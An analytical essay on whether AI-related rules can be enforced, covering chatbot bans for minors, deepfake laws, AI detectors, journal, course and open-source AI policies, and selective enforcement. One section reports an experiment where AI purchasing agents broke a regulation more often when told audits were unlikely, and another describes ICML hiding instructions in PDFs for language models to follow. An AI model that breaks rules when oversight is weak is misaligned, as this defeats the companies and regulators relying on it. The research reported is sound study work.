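The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, for minors. It would also make chatbots verify users' ages (U.S. Senate, *S. 3062*, 2025), and as introduced it would not have accepted a birth date that the user simply typed in. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others.

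The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. Both chambers must still pass it. In June the House passed its own child-safety package, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes the differences between the chambers as an obstacle to any federal law. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

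States have moved faster. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, lets minors use companion chatbots but regulates how the chatbots behave. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, follow a protocol when a user mentions suicide, and restrict sexual content for users they know to be minors. People injured by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill and in the same week vetoed a stricter one, warning that it could amount to a total ban on AI use by minors. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that forbids companies to offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

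Geist opposes such bans chiefly because he thinks a teenager who can't use ChatGPT or Claude is likely to turn to an open-weight model on a laptop or to an offshore service with no safety team. The large companies at least employ people to direct suicidal users to help, and they have reputations to protect. Geist also thinks chatbots are harder to define than social media platforms, because the same models run inside search engines, office software and thousands of other products. Companies can exploit that difficulty. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to word state laws to exempt some of their main products.

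Switching can cancel out a ban's benefit, depending on how many teenagers switch and how much worse the alternatives are. If a ban removes 100 teenagers from a mainstream companion chatbot and 20 of them move to an unregulated one, total harm falls unless the unregulated chatbot is more than five times as dangerous. If 50 move, the ban backfires if the unregulated chatbot is more than twice as dangerous. Nobody has measured how many teenagers switch chatbots after a ban or how much more dangerous the alternatives are. The calculation also leaves out the help with homework or coding that teenagers lose under a broader ban, a loss that matters a great deal to Geist.

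Supporters of a ban blame the mainstream products. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, attributes addiction, suicide and violence to "dangerously designed products" from large technology companies. On that view, mainstream and offshore companions differ less in safety than Geist assumes, and a law that changes what the largest companies offer is worth having even if some teenagers go elsewhere.

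Supporters can also point out that installing and running a model takes more effort than opening an app, and that a lonely 13-year-old may not bother. Australian teenagers stayed on banned social media platforms largely because their friends were there. A chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends have all given it up, so a teenager who complies isn't cut off from them. But a teenager can also switch to an unregulated chatbot without persuading friends to move too.

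AI providers may be able to recognise children more easily than pornography sites can, because people talk to chatbots at length. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced software that estimates whether a user is a minor from how they use their account. Adults it mistakes for minors may have to prove their age.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose (2026) favours parental controls and targeted safeguards, and regards age verification and blanket bans as failed ideas borrowed from social media policy. California's law fits that advice better than New York's bill. A teenager has little reason to leave a chatbot that is still available, so rules on how it behaves drive fewer users to worse services. But some of the protections apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor.

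### Sexual deepfakes

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to delete identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that fail to comply.

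The removal duty is enforceable because victims report the images, so officials don't have to search the internet, and there is a dated record if a platform ignores a request. But the 48-hour deadline is long enough for an image to spread through a school, and victims have to find the copies and report them to each platform. A slightly altered image may need a new request. Critics also worry that platforms will delete lawful images instead of checking each complaint. Another bill, described in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), would go beyond sexual images and require platforms to remove AI-made images of anyone who had not licensed them.

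Governments have also acted against "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were either offline or blocked in California. People elsewhere could still use the blocked sites, as could Californians with a VPN.

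Service providers can force the closure of a site that no court has reached by withdrawing their services. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. That year, the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. A few American companies could therefore disrupt most of these sites, even where the owners are anonymous or abroad.

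However, some of the supply moved to other sites. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on another site, Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. The models were open-weight, so people who had already downloaded them could post them elsewhere.

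Hosted tools are easier to change. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, after users had it undress women in photographs. Several regulators also opened investigations. Within weeks, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

This evidence shows that governments can close particular sites and force large companies to change their products. Nobody knows whether people now make fewer sexual deepfakes, because there is no way to count the images they make on their own computers and keep to themselves.

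### Rules on uses instead of models

Since governments can't recall open-weight models, they could leave models alone and punish harmful uses. Using a cloned voice to trick someone out of money is fraud whether the software came from an American company or a Chinese download site. Rules on uses also don't restrict the many people who use the same model harmlessly, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite the rules for each new model. Such rules work well when the use harms someone who can complain, or leaves public evidence, such as an invented citation in a court filing.

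Rules on users work badly when the use stays private. If a teenager spends every night talking to an AI companion on a home computer, no official will find out. A rule on hosted services can prevent some of this use, because the provider can refuse the request before any harm occurs.

Punishment after the fact is also inadequate for the worst uses. A person with $50,000 in savings can't compensate the victims of a cyberattack that does $10 million of damage, and a fine can't undo the attack. The attacker may also live in a country that won't cooperate. Restricting hosted models and the release of new open-weight ones may be worthwhile for capabilities this dangerous, even though it only delays misuse. It would be hard to justify the same restrictions to stop a student from generating an essay or someone from generating a tasteless joke.

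### Telling an AI agent about the fine

Some of the users that rules have to influence are now AI agents, which act on behalf of a person or company. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Each had instructions to keep costs down and a regulation requiring purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the regulation cost an extra $2,400.

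When the instructions stated the rule without mentioning a penalty, the models obeyed it 98 percent of the time on average. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the average fell to 84 percent. Becker's theory predicts the opposite, because even a small chance of a fine should deter more than none. Seven of the twelve models obeyed less often and five did not change. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell the most, from 100 percent to 34 percent. Some models apparently treated the fine as a price, much as Funk suspected non-voters in Zurich did.

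The models were told that enforcement was weak, so this comparison doesn't show how they would respond to a strict rule with frequent audits and a heavy fine. Across more than 6,000 violations in the wider set of experiments, 96 percent of the models' explanations mentioned the rule they were breaking, so a company that read its agents' explanations could catch nearly all of the violations.

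## Bans on AI use in courses, journals and software projects

A course, journal or volunteer software project can't order a company to withdraw a model, as the American government did with Fable 5, so it has to apply its rules to the people who use AI. These people mostly work in private, and what they hand in may look like their own work, so opponents call these rules unenforceable more often than any others.

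### Journals with and without AI policies

The largest study of journal rules on AI found no effect on how much researchers use it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy on AI writing tools. The study statistically estimated the share of AI text in large groups of papers, though not in any single paper. From 2023 that share grew in journals with and without policies, at rates that did not differ significantly.

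This finding provides almost no evidence about bans, because only 27 of the journals with a policy prohibited AI use, too few to study separately, while 3,556 required authors to disclose it. Nearly all the journals that required disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, so more AI text in those journals isn't evidence that authors broke the rules.

The figures on disclosure are more damaging. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 disclosed AI use, or about 0.1 percent. The rate had risen to 0.43 percent by early 2025, but about 40 papers still showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Some authors may have used AI only to polish their English, which the method can't distinguish from generating paragraphs. Others may have told the editor in a cover letter that readers never see. These explanations probably don't account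 for such a wide gap.

Roughly two-thirds of journals have an AI policy, and two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals. Unless journals with policies publish an unusually small share of all papers, their policies have done little to increase even disclosure. But He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare papers from before and after, and some policies may have been too new to affect papers that take months to publish. Authors also often write a paper before they know which journal will accept it. If they follow the strictest rule they might face, one journal's policy also changes what other journals publish, and a comparison between journals would miss that effect.

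Few authors have much reason to disclose AI use, because admitting it may make reviewers suspicious and hiding it usually has no consequences. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tried to change this for its 2026 edition by announcing that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use of language models. It can apply this penalty only if it can detect the use.

### How well detectors work

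Daniel Linna's complaint that detection software is unreliable no longer applies to the best detectors when they check unedited text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on about 36,000 documents, in which the commercial detector Pangram and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind. Checking is also cheap, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well for $27 per 1,000 documents.

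The share of accusations that are false depends on how common cheating is, as well as on the detector. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones will flag 80 of the 100 and 9 of the other 900, so about one accusation in ten will be false. If AI wrote only 10 of the essays, the same detector would flag 8 of them and about 10 human ones, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

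| AI essays among 1,000 | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True accusations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.01% | 97 | About 0.1 |
| 100, all disguised | 4% | 0.01% | 4 | About 0.1 |

The last row shows what can happen when students try to hide their use of AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran AI-written abstracts of research papers through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4 percent of them. The Pangram version was older than the one Desai and colleagues tested, so the current one may do better. Simpler tricks help less. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors' styles, the June 2026 versions of three detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the results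 overall, but about a quarter or more of the scientific passages.

Detectors also flag AI editing that a course permits. Karr and colleagues also had a model reword abstracts that researchers had already published, and detectors flagged 38 to 80 percent of the reworded versions, depending on the detector and the period. Suppose that 300 of the 900 honest students had used AI to reword their own sentences, as their course allowed. Even at the lowest of these rates, the detector would flag 114 of them. Those students would have used AI without breaking the rule. Under a total ban such as Berkeley's, the same 114 flags would correctly identify violations. A total ban is therefore easier to enforce with a detector than a rule that allows some rewriting.

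An institution can reduce false accusations by acting only on the clearest results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on real application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false alarms, but considerably more when a verdict of "mixed" counted as AI use. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions first decide how many errors they will tolerate and then choose a detector. With a cap of 0.5 percent on false alarms, no more than four or five of every 900 honest students would be falsely accused on average.

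### Hidden instructions

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) enforced a ban on AI without a detector. In 2026 it had two policies for its paper reviewers. One prohibited language models at any stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. The other let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and to polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the strict one.

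The organisers then hid an instruction, invisible to human readers, in the PDF of every submitted paper. It was for any language model to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer's chance of getting any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. In earlier tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

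*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method exposed AI use in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. A person checked each case. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted. The organisers put the chance of even one wrong accusation at 1 in 10,000.

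ICML therefore caught hundreds of people who had broken the rule in private. But its organisers concede that the trick is easy to get round and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The trick mostly caught reviewers who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer. Nobody knows how many others reworded the answer or removed the instruction. Rejecting a reviewer's own paper also punishes any co-authors who had no part in the review.

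An instructor can hide a similar instruction in an essay assignment. A student who types the question in their own words avoids it, and a blind student's screen reader might read the instruction aloud.

### Version histories and oral questioning

In 2026 NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, required its position papers, which are essays arguing for a view, to be written substantially by people. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and had to attest that they had complied. According to NeurIPS (2026), the AI detector Pangram flagged every passage in 28 percent of the submissions, up from 8 percent in 2025. The rule didn't stop AI writing from spreading, though it may have discouraged some authors.

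To be more cautious, the organisers ran the detector again on shorter passages. They rejected 178 of 969 papers without a normal right of appeal and requested version histories for another 123. Authors in this second group had to show that they had developed the paper's content before AI edited it and had checked the result. In a small test on passages from ten older papers, Pangram flagged none of the edits that the policy allowed, so the high rates Karr and colleagues found may come from heavier rewriting or an older version of the detector.

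Authors who had denied using AI, or had declared nothing, had their papers disqualified if Pangram flagged at least half of the text. For everyone else the threshold was 80 percent or higher. The higher threshold gave authors a reason to be honest about using AI, which a ban alone doesn't do.

Requiring a version history puts the burden of proof on the author. This is hard on people whose writing program doesn't save old drafts, and a determined cheat can fake a history by typing out AI-generated text over several days.

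Instructors can also question students about their work. A ten-minute conversation with each of 100 students takes almost 17 hours, so it is more practical as a follow-up to a suspicious essay than as a check on everyone. Questioning tests whether students understand the work rather than who wrote it, so a student who has studied a chatbot's essay may pass and a nervous student who wrote every word may fail. If the course exists to teach the material, passing a student who understands it but didn't write the essay is a tolerable error. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a detector's score as weak evidence and combining it with drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation.

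### Who obeys a ban

Some students would follow a ban even if they could easily get away with breaking it. For *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (2024), Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson surveyed 595 students at a Norwegian business school between November 2023 and April 2024. Some students read about a course that allowed generative AI, others read about one that banned it, and all said whether they would use AI in the course.

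| | Would use AI if allowed | Would use AI if banned |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% |

The ban discouraged about a quarter of the men and nearly half of the women who would otherwise have used AI. This widened the gender gap in AI use from less than 5 percentage points to 21. Women with the best school grades were especially likely to comply.

This is evidence of unequal compliance, but whether it hurts women depends on what AI does for students. If it improves their grades and the instructor marks on a curve, the ban shifts marks from women to men. Women who comply may also be at a disadvantage when they look for work. Carvajal and colleagues asked 1,143 managers to rate imaginary job candidates, and women with top grades scored 7.6 percent higher if they had AI skills. The study didn't measure learning, but if chatbots keep students from learning to write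 and reason, the men who ignore the ban are mostly harming themselves.

The study did measure intentions, and the ban changed them substantially for both sexes, which counts against the claim that a ban on private AI use achieves nothing. But students facing a real deadline may not act as they said they would in an imaginary course. If women feel more pressure to give the approved answer, the real gap between the sexes is smaller than the reported one. The school also ranked near the top in Norway for AI use, and chatbots have improved greatly since the study, so both the benefit of cheating and the size of the gap may have changed.

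### What software projects ask of contributors

Most open-source projects with an AI policy don't ban AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, mostly from popular projects, and found that 83.3 percent allow or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbid it. About half require disclosure, and two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code. Half of the policies in a related sample had already changed, often to tighten quality controls or clarify disclosure.

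| Type of rule | Example | What maintainers have to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Zig, Gentoo | AI helped to produce the work | Contributors can hide it |
| Disclosure | Spec Kit | The contributor used AI and didn't admit it | Contributors can hide it, though with less reason to |
| Responsibility | FreeCAD, Kyverno | The contributor can't explain or defend the work | Maintainers spend time finding out |
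| Ordinary quality standards | curl | The work is poor | Maintainers have to review all of it |

Disclosure mainly helps reviewers decide how closely to check a contribution. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that the policy of Spec Kit, a programming toolkit, gives this reason. But many rules are vague about what must be disclosed. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) describes projects that ask contributors to disclose "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" use without saying how much use that means. A contributor who accepted three suggested lines can honestly disagree with a maintainer about whether to disclose them.

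Maintainers can apply a responsibility rule without knowing who or what wrote the code. The FreeCAD project, which develops design software, discourages AI use but allows it if contributors review the result and can explain their decisions. Maintainers can test this in the ordinary discussion of a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code.

Maintainers lack time for that discussion. Kyverno, a tool for managing cloud software, adopted a rule requiring disclosure and ownership after maintainers found 20 pull requests opened in 15 minutes, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project. If a maintainer needed 20 minutes per pull request to discover that its author didn't understand it, handling all 20 would take almost seven hours. CNCF still thinks that resisting AI entirely is unlikely to be sustainable.

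Yang and colleagues sorted 67 projects by their main approach to AI contributions. Fourteen treated them as unacceptable in principle, 40 accepted them under special conditions, and 13 relied on the quality standards they applied to all contributions. The study didn't measure whether contributors obeyed, so it can't show which approach works best.

### The case for a ban that maintainers can't police

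Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system, banned AI-made contributions knowing that it couldn't detect most violations. When a colleague worried that the proposal was "slightly performative", Górny, who had proposed the ban, replied in *RFC* (2024) that reliable detection probably wasn't feasible and that Gentoo shouldn't hunt for suspicious contributions anyway. The ban's purpose was to state that the project didn't want AI-made work and to ask people kindly not to send it. Gentoo's council approved the ban unanimously in April 2024, as Górny announced.

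A request like this can work on people who want to help. A volunteer gains little by deceiving maintainers they hope to work with, and can take AI-written code to one of the many projects that accept it. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, maintain their own version of the programming language Zig. Willison (2026) reports that they made its compiler four times as fast for their purposes, but said they had no plans to offer the code to Zig because of its AI ban. A less honest developer might have submitted it without mentioning AI. Zig may not have lost much, since a core contributor said it wouldn't have accepted the code anyway.

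A ban also gives maintainers a reason to reject work quickly. If a contributor admits that a model wrote a 10,000-line submission, they don't have to list its faults. But projects can also reject work quickly without a ban. Hora and colleagues found that closing pull requests aggressively was the most common defence against low-quality AI work, although most of the policies they studied permit AI. Quick rejection can also be careless. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined a sample of pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI "slop". Maintainers closed some only because the code "looks AI to me" and most without any comment, though some maintainers may have explained themselves elsewhere.

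Zig's ban has a more ambitious aim, which is to save its maintainers' time for newcomers who might become trusted colleagues. Cro (2026) explains in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* that helping a newcomer fix a first pull request often takes longer than writing the code oneself, and that the maintainers do it as a bet on the person. They don't have time to bet on everyone, and most of the AI users they have dealt with turned out badly, so they would rather bet on other people. Cro thinks critics who say it is impossible to know whether AI wrote a contribution have missed this point.

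Cro's argument partly addresses the objection. If Zig cares mainly about long relationships with contributors, it can tolerate misjudging a single pull request, because someone who doesn't understand the code will probably reveal that later. Several contributors who denied using AI revealed that they had when they passed on a model's mistaken answers in follow-up discussions. But this detection depends on the model making mistakes, and models make fewer each year. A skilled programmer who uses AI discreetly might never be noticed, but might also be a good colleague.

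Opponents reply that a ban rewards concealment. At Wafrn, a small social network, for example, the maintainer cyrneko writes that when a contribution seems suspicious, they ask whether the author used AI. They reject the contribution if the author says yes and use their own judgement if the author says no, so an AI user who is asked can get the contribution accepted only by lying. If Wafrn discovers the lie, it rewrites the code and excludes the contributor, which makes lying riskier for anyone who wants to stay.

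cyrneko reports that no AI-generated code has entered Wafrn since the ban. Maintainers can't count what they failed to notice, so this is better evidence that obvious AI submissions stayed away than that all of them did. If obvious submissions were the main burden, the ban has achieved most of what Wafrn needed.

A disclosure rule gives people less reason to lie than a ban does, provided that maintainers don't routinely reject whatever people disclose. But it doesn't suit every project. The NetBSD project, which develops an operating system, presumes that AI-generated code is legally tainted because nobody can be sure whose code the model learned from. Disclosure would reveal that problem but not solve it. A ban doesn't solve it either if contributors conceal their AI use, because the code still ends up in the system.

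### Changing the task or the entry point

Institutions can also reduce how much a rule depends on detection. A supervised exam still prohibits AI, but an invigilator can see a phone or a second screen. Supervision makes unequal compliance much less likely, because students who would ignore a ban at home have to obey it too. Allowing AI also nearly closed the gender gap in the Norwegian survey, but that doesn't help a course meant to teach students to write without AI.

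Supervision changes what a course can test. Nobody can research and revise a 20-page paper in three hours, and a timed exam favours people who write quickly. An instructor could let students use AI on the paper and then test them on its subject in a supervised room, though this would mean extra marking. A journal can't watch researchers work for months, but it can check their references and ask for their data and code, which catches some of the errors that make careless AI use harmful.

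*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) describes several software projects that have changed how they accept contributions. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes pull requests from outsiders and directs them to discuss their ideas first. The web browser Ladybird no longer accepts outside pull requests, although AI may not be the only reason. Ghostty, a terminal program, asks contributors to link each pull request to an issue that the maintainers have already accepted. Maintainers can apply these rules in seconds without guessing whether AI wrote the code.

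Other projects have changed people's incentives. According to Yang and colleagues, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because the money encouraged people to submit invented ones. Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg, another hosting site, partly because GitHub kept pushing its users towards AI features. Zig expected the move to reduce violations of its ban.

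These measures also affect people who never used AI. A closed project turns away careful newcomers along with the spam, and ending rewards may discourage honest security researchers. Closing to outsiders, as Ladybird did, would suit Zig poorly because Zig depends on finding future colleagues among strangers. Zig may lose less from a ban that some strangers break than from a rule it could enforce perfectly by admitting none of them.

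## How rarely enforced rules become selectively enforced

If 10,000 people break a rule and officials can handle 100 cases, the officials have to choose which 100 to pursue. They usually take the violations that are easiest to see or prove, or that someone has complained about, and some officials go after people they dislike. A police officer notices a joint on a street corner but not one in a living room. An instructor who suspects ten students and has time for one hearing may pick the student who has already partly confessed.

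Suppose the 10,000 violators belong to two groups of 5,000, and officials watch one group three times as closely as the other. The closely watched group will account for 75 of the 100 cases. Its members face a 1.5 percent chance of punishment, while members of the other group face a 0.5 percent chance for the same conduct. Officials who consult their own records will find three offenders from the closely watched group for every one from the other, and may sincerely conclude that they are watching the right group.

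More enforcement doesn't remove the difference until there is a great deal of it.

| Cases officials can handle | Risk in the closely watched group | Risk in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 5% |
| 6,667 | 100% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

If officials can catch ten times as many people, the closely watched group is still caught at three times the rate of the other group, but the gap between the two rates grows from 1 percentage point to 10. The ratio starts to fall only after officials have caught everyone in the closely watched group.

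### Prosecutors as lawmakers

In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001), the American legal scholar William Stuntz argued that legislatures help create selective enforcement by writing criminal laws too broadly. Legislators win votes by adding crimes and seldom by removing them. Prosecutors welcome the additions because overlapping offences give them more charges they can offer to drop in exchange for a guilty plea. Neither group has much reason to worry that a statute covers too many people, since prosecutors won't charge most of them. This shifts power to prosecutors, who choose the cases and whom Stuntz called "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers". He thought that someone who read the criminal code to find out what conduct leads to prison would be seriously misled.

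Another legal scholar, Darryl Brown, replied in 2007 that legislatures repeal and narrow crimes more often than this account suggests. Most local prosecutors in the United States are also elected. But voters can judge only the decisions they know about, and a decision not to charge someone rarely makes the news.

A broad AI ban gives an instructor a similar power, and the broader the ban, the more students depend on the instructor's goodwill. Berkeley's law school forbids using AI even to correct grammar, so an instructor who wants to punish a particular student has a good chance of finding a violation, and can overlook the same violation by a favourite.

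In *Self-Defeating Crimes* (2000), Stuntz argued that uneven enforcement can weaken the norms behind vice laws, such as bans on drug use, gambling and prostitution. Police enforce these laws mainly in poor city neighbourhoods, where people deal drugs outdoors and arrests are easy. Residents come to see the laws as aimed at them, while people elsewhere break them without being condemned. Similarly, if a professor pursues only clumsy AI essays, students may conclude that the offence is clumsiness and feel the shame that Kotsko hopes for only if they are caught.

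There is little direct evidence for this effect. Gallup found that American support for legal cannabis rose from 12 percent in 1969 to 68 percent in 2024, during decades of heavy and uneven enforcement. That fits Stuntz's theory, but there were other reasons for attitudes to change, including the growing number of people who had tried the drug.

### Cannabis arrests

American police arrest Black people for cannabis possession at 3.64 times the rate for white people, according to *Black People Still Almost Four Times More Likely to Get Arrested*, the American Civil Liberties Union's summary of its study of arrests from 2010 to 2018. The ACLU found a gap in every state and in more than 96 percent of the counties it examined. Rates of use differ much less. In the federal government's 2022–2024 drug survey, 25.3 percent of Black adults and 24.4 percent of white adults had used cannabis in the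 past year, a difference that SAMHSA's *Marijuana Use or Opioid Misuse in the Past Year* (2025) treats as statistically insignificant.

Newer arrest data show the same pattern, though they are poor. Filter's *What the Latest Chaotic FBI Data Say About US Drug Arrests* reports that Black people made up 42 percent of recorded arrests for cannabis possession in 2024, about three times their share of the population. But many police departments send the FBI incomplete data or none, and tables in the same FBI report give totals for drug offences ranging from 822,000 to 1.8 million. Investigations of single departments avoid some of these problems. The Justice Department found that police in Memphis cited or arrested Black adults for possession at 5.2 times the rate for white adults between 2018 and 2023.

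These figures don't prove that officers treat Black and white smokers differently. The survey measures whether people used cannabis in the past year, but an arrest also depends on how often they use it, whether they use it outdoors, and how many police patrol the area. Police departments send more officers to neighbourhoods with more violent crime, and those officers come across more cannabis, so part of the gap could arise without any hostility. Someone in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood still runs a much higher risk of arrest than someone who smokes as much in a quiet suburb.

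Legalisation has greatly reduced cannabis arrests without closing the gap between Black and white arrest rates. Five states recorded fewer than 100 arrests each for cannabis possession in 2025, while Texas recorded 28,943, according to *60 Percent of All Marijuana Arrests Nationwide Occurred in These Ten States* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis. In California, which legalised cannabis in 2016, the ratio of Black to white arrest rates rose from 3.51 that year to 6.4 in 2025, as California NORML calculates from state figures in *Blacks and Latinos Disproportionately Arrested for Cannabis Crimes in California*.

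Police in California made only 2,432 cannabis arrests in 2025, or about 20 for every 100,000 Black residents and 3 for every 100,000 white ones. With so few arrests, the rising ratio does not mean that legalisation made matters worse for Black Californians. The remaining offences include unlicensed growing and selling, so rates of use are no longer the right comparison. Legalisation protected most people by removing the grounds for arresting them, but police still enforce the smaller set of remaining offences unevenly.

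### Unsolved murders

Police enforce the law against murder less often when the victim is Black. The Washington Post examined 50,000 American homicides from 2007 to 2017 and found that police made an arrest in 63 percent of cases with a white victim and 46 percent with a Black victim. APM Reports (2024) found a similar gap in St. Louis, where nearly 90 percent of homicide victims are Black. Between 2014 and 2023, police there solved two-thirds of killings of white people and fewer than half of killings of Black people.

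Some murders are easier to solve than others, whatever the victim's race. Asher notes that gun killings tend to be harder to solve. A killing by a partner or relative is usually easier to solve than one by a stranger. To separate race from such differences, Campedelli's *Homicides involving Black victims are less likely to be cleared* (2024) matched cases from 1991 to 2020 on the victim's age and sex, the number of offenders and victims, the decade, the state, the police agency and other factors. It also allowed for the weapon and the circumstances of the killing. Police were still 3.4 to 4.8 percent less likely to clear a case if the victim was Black.

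That is much smaller than the gap in the Post's figures, although the two studies cover different places and years, so their results aren't directly comparable. Matching by police agency also excludes from the comparison any disadvantage that comes from living under an overstretched department. If detectives in a mostly Black city each have twice as many cases as detectives in a mostly white one, fewer Black families will see an arrest, but a comparison within each department won't show that difference.

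People close to the problem disagree about the remaining disparity. In the CBS News report *Black and Hispanic murders are less likely to be solved*, former Dallas police chief Renee Hall said that every homicide gets the same attention. Jesuorobo Enobakhare, who chaired the city's police oversight board, said that witnesses in minority communities are less comfortable coming forward, partly because of police killings and slow responses to calls. If distrust is the reason, heavy enforcement of minor laws may contribute to weak enforcement of serious ones. For example, a man police have searched for cannabis several times may not want to tell them who he saw running from a shooting.

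Murder law is therefore also enforced selectively, yet nobody concludes that legislatures should repeal it. The families of Black victims want more arrests.

### Who gets accused of using AI

Unlike most people arrested over cannabis, many people accused of using AI may be innocent. False accusations can still fall on one group more than another, much as cannabis arrests do.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They ran seven AI detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English test. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly but labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as machine-written. Eighty-nine of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.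 *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mistakenly attributes this figure to a single detector.

Liang and colleagues traced the errors to *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Chatbots tend to choose predictable words, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. The detectors flagged more of the American essays after the researchers had ChatGPT simplify their vocabulary. They flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, so an honest student could have escaped suspicion by using AI.

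This study is now weak evidence about the best detectors. It was small, and it compared test-takers with schoolchildren writing on different subjects. Turnitin, a detection company with an interest in the answer, responded that its tool treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts of under 300 words, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the English texts that people had written, so it made no false accusations that could have fallen unequally on different groups. But a clean overall result is weaker evidence about a small group. If 500 of those texts had come from non-native writers, finding no errors among them would still be compatible with a false alarm rate of about 0.6 percent for that group.

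Researchers are still working out how much language itself matters, since non-native writers may also differ from native ones in subject, discipline and habits. To keep the author and content constant, *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts. Until recently, there was only anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's.

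With current detectors, the larger inequality may come from AI editing. Karr and colleagues found that detectors flag many texts that a model has only reworded. Students who write in a second language have more reason to ask for this help, so where a course permits it, they will probably be falsely accused more often than others.

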